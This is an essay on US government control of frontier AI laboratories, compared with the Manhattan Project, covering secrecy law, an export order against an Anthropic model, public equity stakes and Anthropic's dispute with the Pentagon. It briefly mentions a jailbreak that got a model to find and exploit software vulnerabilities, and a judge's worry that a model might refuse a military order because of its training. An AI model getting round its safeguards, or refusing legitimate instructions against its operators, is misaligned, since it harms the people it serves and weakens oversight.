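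One relevant case, from the 1990s, concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. The courts held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. They did not extend this to object code, which only a machine reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it settles little.

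Mark and Scher reason that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are the billions of numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Mark and Scher think the amendment also protects text that a person writes with a model. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of models more easily than it could restrict papers about how to build them.

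A secrecy law for AI would also start from a worse position than the 1946 Act did. Bomb-making was already mostly secret by then, whereas AI researchers have published their methods openly for decades, and many of the best researchers are in other countries. Enforcement would be awkward because a trial can expose more secrets. Even when the government accused Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 of giving Israel about 150 documents, some with Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, it brought espionage charges and none under the Atomic Energy Act.

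Mark and Scher suggest that born secrecy may be part of the reason nuclear weapons spread slowly. The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably mattered more. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which the United States already restricts through export controls.

### If a model produces a bomb design

Secrecy law may already cover one kind of AI output. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject and does not mention who or what produced it. If a model worked out a correct, unpublished way to build a nuclear weapon, the text would be Restricted Data under the government's reading of the Act, as Morland's article was, but not under the critics' narrower reading. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

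Even on the government's reading, it is unclear who would have broken the law, since guilt depends on what a person intended or had reason to expect. A user who got the design from a model and sold it abroad would be an easy case. The company's guilt would be harder to establish, because it probably would not know what its model had told one user among millions. But if the Energy Department had warned the company and it did nothing, it could not easily claim that it had no reason to expect harm. The department could also seek an injunction, as it did in 1979.

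The Energy Department's 1998 rule requires a personal, written decision from the Secretary or deputy, which is hardly practical for an AI service that answers millions of questions a day. Companies also have a version of Bradbury's problem, because officials cannot tell them which answers are correct without giving away the secret.

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that they had built a partial solution together. It is a classifier, an automated filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the born-secret rule has also worked mostly through cooperation.

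### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give their supplies the highest priority rating. Despite the program's name, the commission did not propose putting AI researchers under the Army.

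Contracts would give the government less control over AI research than they gave it over atomic research in 1942. Nobody else was going to pay for Oak Ridge and Hanford, but AI companies have private investors and customers, and could refuse terms they disliked. President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme builds AI tools for science around the Energy Department's laboratories and leaves the companies in private hands.

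The priority rating comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used another part of the Act to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

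It is unclear how far the government could use Title I to direct a laboratory's research. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, in a dispute over military use of its models. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that the answer depended on what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. An order to supply a product the company already sells fits the idea of a priority contract much better than an order to train a new model to the government's design. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days.

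Title II of the Act once allowed the President to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, Truman had seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute without relying on any statute, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. That decision would be an obstacle for a president who tried to seize an AI laboratory, and the Constitution would also require the government to pay for what it took.

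The rest of the Act is also temporary. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed 30 September as the expiry date for most of the Act's powers, and a bill then in Congress would extend them by five years.

### Control by steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the government would eventually combine the leading laboratories into a single project. Other researchers expect "soft nationalisation", in which officials gain control through smaller measures while the companies stay privately owned. The government might begin by asking for reports on large training runs and early access to models. Later it could station inspectors in the laboratories, approve training runs in advance, decide which customers may buy access, or appoint directors.

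These researchers argue that a full takeover would cost too much and damage the competition that put American companies ahead. It would also be hard to separate a laboratory like Google DeepMind from the rest of Google. They think the government could get nearly everything it needs for national security without owning anything.

Control over the atomic bomb also came in steps, from blocked publications around 1940 to a legal monopoly in 1946. But the government never had to seize a working atomic industry, because none existed.

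The US government has both introduced and withdrawn controls on AI. Biden introduced a reporting rule, which Trump cancelled. In May 2025, Trump's administration also withdrew a rule that would have put some model weights under export control.

### Voluntary access, then an order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The examination period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

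The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities. The government can therefore keep secret what it learns about a private company's model, and it shares the results with developers only "as appropriate". The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for cyber defence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including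 its own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut out everyone.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to show how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the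 company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little for security, since those models stayed available.

### Was it an export?

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell one company that it needs an export licence without any public rule-making. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use export law against people merely using a model.

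Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

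Commerce could reply that access does give away the technology, because a rival can question a model many times and train a copy on the answers. It could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. The second argument is better, but it only supports blocking those answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that it thought the law had a gap.

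A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on them less likely.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, quick reports on serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was not new, because Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the promises went further than the voluntary order of 2 June, and Anthropic announced them on the day the controls ended. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

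### Who should be able to stop a release?

There is a good case for letting the government block a dangerous model. The company earns money from the model while other people bear most of the risk, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Intelligence agencies may also know of threats that the company doesn't. Anthropic accepts the principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable.

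The Fable 5 order is a poor example of how to use such a power. Officials gave no detailed reasons and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. They were also already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The order may still have been an honest response to a security report, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether it was. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. He thinks Congress will have to set standards and a procedure if the federal government wants to switch models on and off.

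The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. This argument is less convincing for Fable 5, because Anthropic controlled access to it and shut it down within hours. It is much stronger against controls on published weights.

### Shares for the public

That summer the government was also discussing owning part of the AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a public stake to officials for some time, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. That week Trump said he wanted to create "almost a partnership with the American public". In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed a 5% stake, under a plan for each leading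 American AI company to put 5% of its equity into a common investment vehicle. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join, according to Tom's Hardware.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). That is roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, but the stake would give the government little control, since the other shareholders could easily outvote it. Sanders wants voting shares, and holding half of them would let a public fund block almost anything.

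His plan would need an act of Congress. A company can also agree to give the government a stake, and the government already holds 9.9% of the chip-maker Intel. But in June, Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies.

Sanders argues that the public should share in AI companies' profits because the companies built AI from human knowledge without permission or payment. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks gave Sanders's proposal that name and warned against nationalisation. Techdirt's Mike Masnick asks what would happen to the public if AI shares fell, and suspects that OpenAI's offer is a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company. An analyst quoted by CTV News expects other countries to demand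 similar stakes in return for access to their markets.

A public stake would also give the government a conflict of interest. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought it regulated too gently. Congress eventually abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government with billions of dollars in AI shares could lose money whenever it blocked a dangerous model.

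## Where does the comparison with frontier AI laboratories break down?

Manhattan Project scientists worked for the state on a weapon the state owned, whereas frontier AI laboratories own their models and sell access to almost anyone. The laboratories can therefore refuse the state's terms, explain why in public and go to court. Anthropic did all three in 2026, after the Pentagon demanded to use its models for any lawful purpose. By October the Pentagon had switched to other companies' models, and there is no sign that it had softened its terms.

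The comparison breaks down mainly over money, ownership and secrecy. It holds up much better once the military has the product.

| Point | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Frontier AI, 2026 | Builders' say compared with 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | The government: $1.83 billion by August 1945 | Mostly investors and customers | More |
| Who owns the product | The government | The company | More |
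| Who holds it | The Army | The company runs its public service; the Pentagon or its contractors run the military's copy | More over the public service, hardly any over the military's copy |
| Civilian buyers | None | Businesses and the public | More, but the state can put pressure on the buyers |
| Weapon or general tool | One weapon with one planned use | A tool with countless uses | Less over any single use |
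| Secrecy | Even the bomb's existence was secret | Companies can discuss models and contract terms; military uses are often secret | More over terms, little over particular uses |
| Changes after delivery | Only the team on Tinian could still interfere | None to the military's copy, but the company trains the next model | Slightly more |
| Leaving for a rival | No rival project they would have joined | Several rivals | More for individual researchers, less for any one company |

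### Money and ownership

The government paid for the whole atomic project, while AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. OpenAI alone is worth about $850 billion, about twenty times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A company can survive losing a customer of that size, but the Met Lab's only customer was the government.

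Once Szilard had sold his patents, he had nothing left to withhold except his own work. Anthropic owns Claude, its family of models, and can attach conditions when it licenses them. Its closest counterpart in the 1940s is probably General Electric, which was able to hold out for better patent terms because the Army needed it. Anthropic, however, was bargaining over what the military would do with its product.

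The objectors of 1945 were employees who disagreed with the people running the project, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with the Pentagon. A researcher who thinks a laboratory's terms are too strict or too lenient still has to persuade an employer first.

Civilian buyers give a laboratory income that the Pentagon doesn't control, but officials can frighten those buyers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the government blacklisted it. The company told the court that the measures, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth $100 million a year or less, at most a twentieth of that, so most of the threatened loss was business from other customers.

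### Who can change the model after delivery

Anthropic can switch off a model that it runs on its own service, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but it can't switch off the military's copy. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see what military users ask it. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

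Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore only promises in a contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, the company might never have found out. In this respect, its engineers were in much the same position as the Los Alamos physicists after the bombs left for Tinian.

AI laboratories have a power that the physicists lacked, because training affects which requests a model refuses, whereas nobody could have designed the bomb not to explode over a city. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly train its moral views into a military model before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the government's file to explain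 why the tests would miss such tampering. The tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare situation, but that is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than the others.

The Pentagon also needs newer models. Engineers can't update Claude like ordinary software, so they have to train a replacement. A laboratory that stops supplying new models sets the military back, unless a rival's are as good.

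### A tool with many uses

Szilard could object to a single event, an atomic attack on Japan, while Anthropic had to write rules for whole categories of use. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision.

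Rules like these raise the question of who decides hard cases. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

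Secrecy also affects the two cases differently. The petition of July 1945 could not circulate freely because it revealed that a bomb existed. Everyone knows that AI exists, and in January 2026 Amodei published a long essay that discussed the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons. But he could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. An Anthropic executive once asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael held this against the company, although Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

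### Rivals

Rotblat could leave Los Alamos, but he had no rival bomb project to join. An AI researcher can do similar work at a competitor, which gives employees some influence over their company.

The Pentagon can switch suppliers too. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he said he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. In 1944 a mass refusal at Los Alamos could have delayed both bombs, because the Army had no other laboratory to replace it. One AI company's refusal has much less effect when its competitors are willing to sell.

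### The refusal of February 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic clearance for top-secret work. The two restrictions were already in place at the time of the July 2025 agreement, and officials had not treated them as a security risk.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put the same clause into every contract for AI services.

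Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts by email for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

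At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

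Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" give the access demanded. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal papers were dated 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

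The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders.

### What Anthropic could do that Szilard could not

Groves held Szilard's petition for a week before it was filed away. Anthropic, by contrast, negotiated directly with an under secretary, met the Secretary, published its reasons, and sued in two courts on 9 March.

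Anthropic also found allies whom the Chicago scientists could not have reached. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, who acted for themselves and not their employers.

The lawsuit also made the government produce its reasons, which turned out to be a four-page memorandum by Michael.

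### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic (2026) said in its appeals court brief that they gave him separate powers. Anthropic went before Lin in San Francisco to challenge Hegseth's designation under a 2010 law. Only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit could hear the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

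The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, reasoning that keeping judges out of military procurement during an active conflict mattered more than one company's financial losses. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

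On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that this did not require a bad motive and that the risk depended on what Anthropic did. Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. Under the majority's reading, she thought, any contractor became a risk if it was willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, describes both opinions and sides with Henderson in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

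Katsas also worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That worry is hard to reconcile with the evidence before Lin that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model. It makes more sense if it was about a model refusing an order at a bad moment because of its training.

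The two courts also disagreed about speech. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. As quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he refused the clause.

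Lin read the same events differently. The restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Both readings are partly right. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude, and the publicity helps explain why the government went much further. The appeals court was also judging a narrower measure than Lin, whose case covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Those are much harder to explain as a response to a disagreement over one clause.

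On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, including before the full court. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and that congressional records show Congress had other threats in mind.

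The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive three times in major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the panel's ruling may not last.

### What the state could still do

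The Pentagon moved its work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. By 10 September, 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic, according to its technology chief (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the plan to move the rest. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. The work it had to move to other models included analysing intelligence data in a system called Maven.

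Replacing Claude took about seven months. If Anthropic wins its remaining case, it may recover customers and reputation, but the Pentagon will not have to buy from it again. Lin ruled for the company but left the choice of supplier to the Pentagon.

Anthropic kept its own product out of two uses, at least as far as its contracts reached, but it did not gain a say over whether the military uses AI for them. Szilard could not keep even his own work from being used, because he had no product to withhold. But if another supplier agrees to a use that Anthropic refused, the people affected by it are no better off.

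The government also has legal powers beyond procurement, including the export controls it used against Fable 5. Congress could settle the argument by passing laws on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, which would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier.

### Who should set the terms of war?

There is a serious argument behind Trump and Hegseth's insults. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it. And if every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to remember which ones applied to which system. Teller made a similar argument to Szilard in 1945.

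The supplier's case starts with the fact that companies can normally refuse the military's terms. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. But a refusal is not a veto if the military can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could. His accusation would be much stronger if all the leading laboratories refused the same use, because unelected companies would then be deciding together what the armed forces could do.

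Anthropic's two restrictions also rest on different kinds of knowledge. Its engineers know better than officials whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, much as the physicists knew better whether the bomb would work. An official who overrules them on this takes a risk he is badly placed to judge. The restriction on surveillance is mostly about what the government should be allowed to know about its citizens. Amodei may see sooner than most people what the technology makes possible, but he has no more authority on that question than anyone else, just as Szilard had no special authority over the bomb's use in 1945 despite his foresight.

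Officials were entitled to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic never denied it. But that doesn't settle whether they could also drive away its other customers. If they can, only a very rich company will dare to refuse them. In the Pentagon's defence, the designation the appeals court upheld keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain but lets contractors use it in unrelated work. Other customers can still see from the label, though, that the government considers the company a danger.

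### Arguments over the analogy

People in Washington now often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that these comparisons are misdirecting policy. She wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would leave it little time.

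Gibbons does find one part of the analogy useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks both arrangements put too much responsibility on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person makes that decision.

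Her comparison puts Altman and Amodei in Truman's place, while most writers put them in Oppenheimer's. Hers is more accurate for the public release of a model, because the company usually makes that decision, although the government can intervene. But a president who decides against an attack prevents it, at least for the moment, while a company that holds back a model may only delay the danger until a competitor releases something similar.

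Gibbons quotes two experts who argue in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear world has nothing comparable to the public release of a general-purpose capability. This is probably the best objection to the analogy. The harm from a model comes after its release, when many different people can use it for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The government alone decided how to use the bomb in 1945, whereas people outside the company make most of the decisions about how to use an AI model, and the company has the most influence over those decisions before it releases the model.

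Others still find lessons in the nuclear case, and some look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or to an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both require something to inspect, which for AI would probably mean advanced chips, since a model's weights are easy to copy.

The essay *Are you really in a race?* draws a different lesson from the physicists' mistaken fear of a German bomb, that people should check whether a race exists before speeding it up. That lesson applies to AI regardless of who owns the models. AI companies can learn more about their rivals than the physicists could about Germany, because competitors sell their models openly. But companies may still misjudge what a rival has not released.

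### What carries over

In both cases, the builders could demand more while the government had no substitute for them. Rabi and Bacher kept Los Alamos civilian in 1943 because Groves needed them. Anthropic kept its two restrictions through the July 2025 agreement, but lost the Pentagon's business when Hegseth believed he had other suppliers. A laboratory that wants conditions on military use would do best to get them into the contract early, though it may keep them only until the contract comes up for renegotiation or the buyer finds a more willing supplier.

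Asking for a say can count against whoever asks. Byrnes held it against Szilard that he wanted to help make policy. Michael wrote that the supply chain risk increased when Anthropic "insisted on terms of service" stricter than the law. Neither Byrnes nor Michael needed to show that the other side had leaked or sabotaged anything.

Officials also tolerate people they distrust for as long as they need them. In 1945 the Interim Committee put off removing "undesirable scientists" until at least after the test. In February 2026 Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a betrayal and, in the same post, required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. That April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, the company's newest model.
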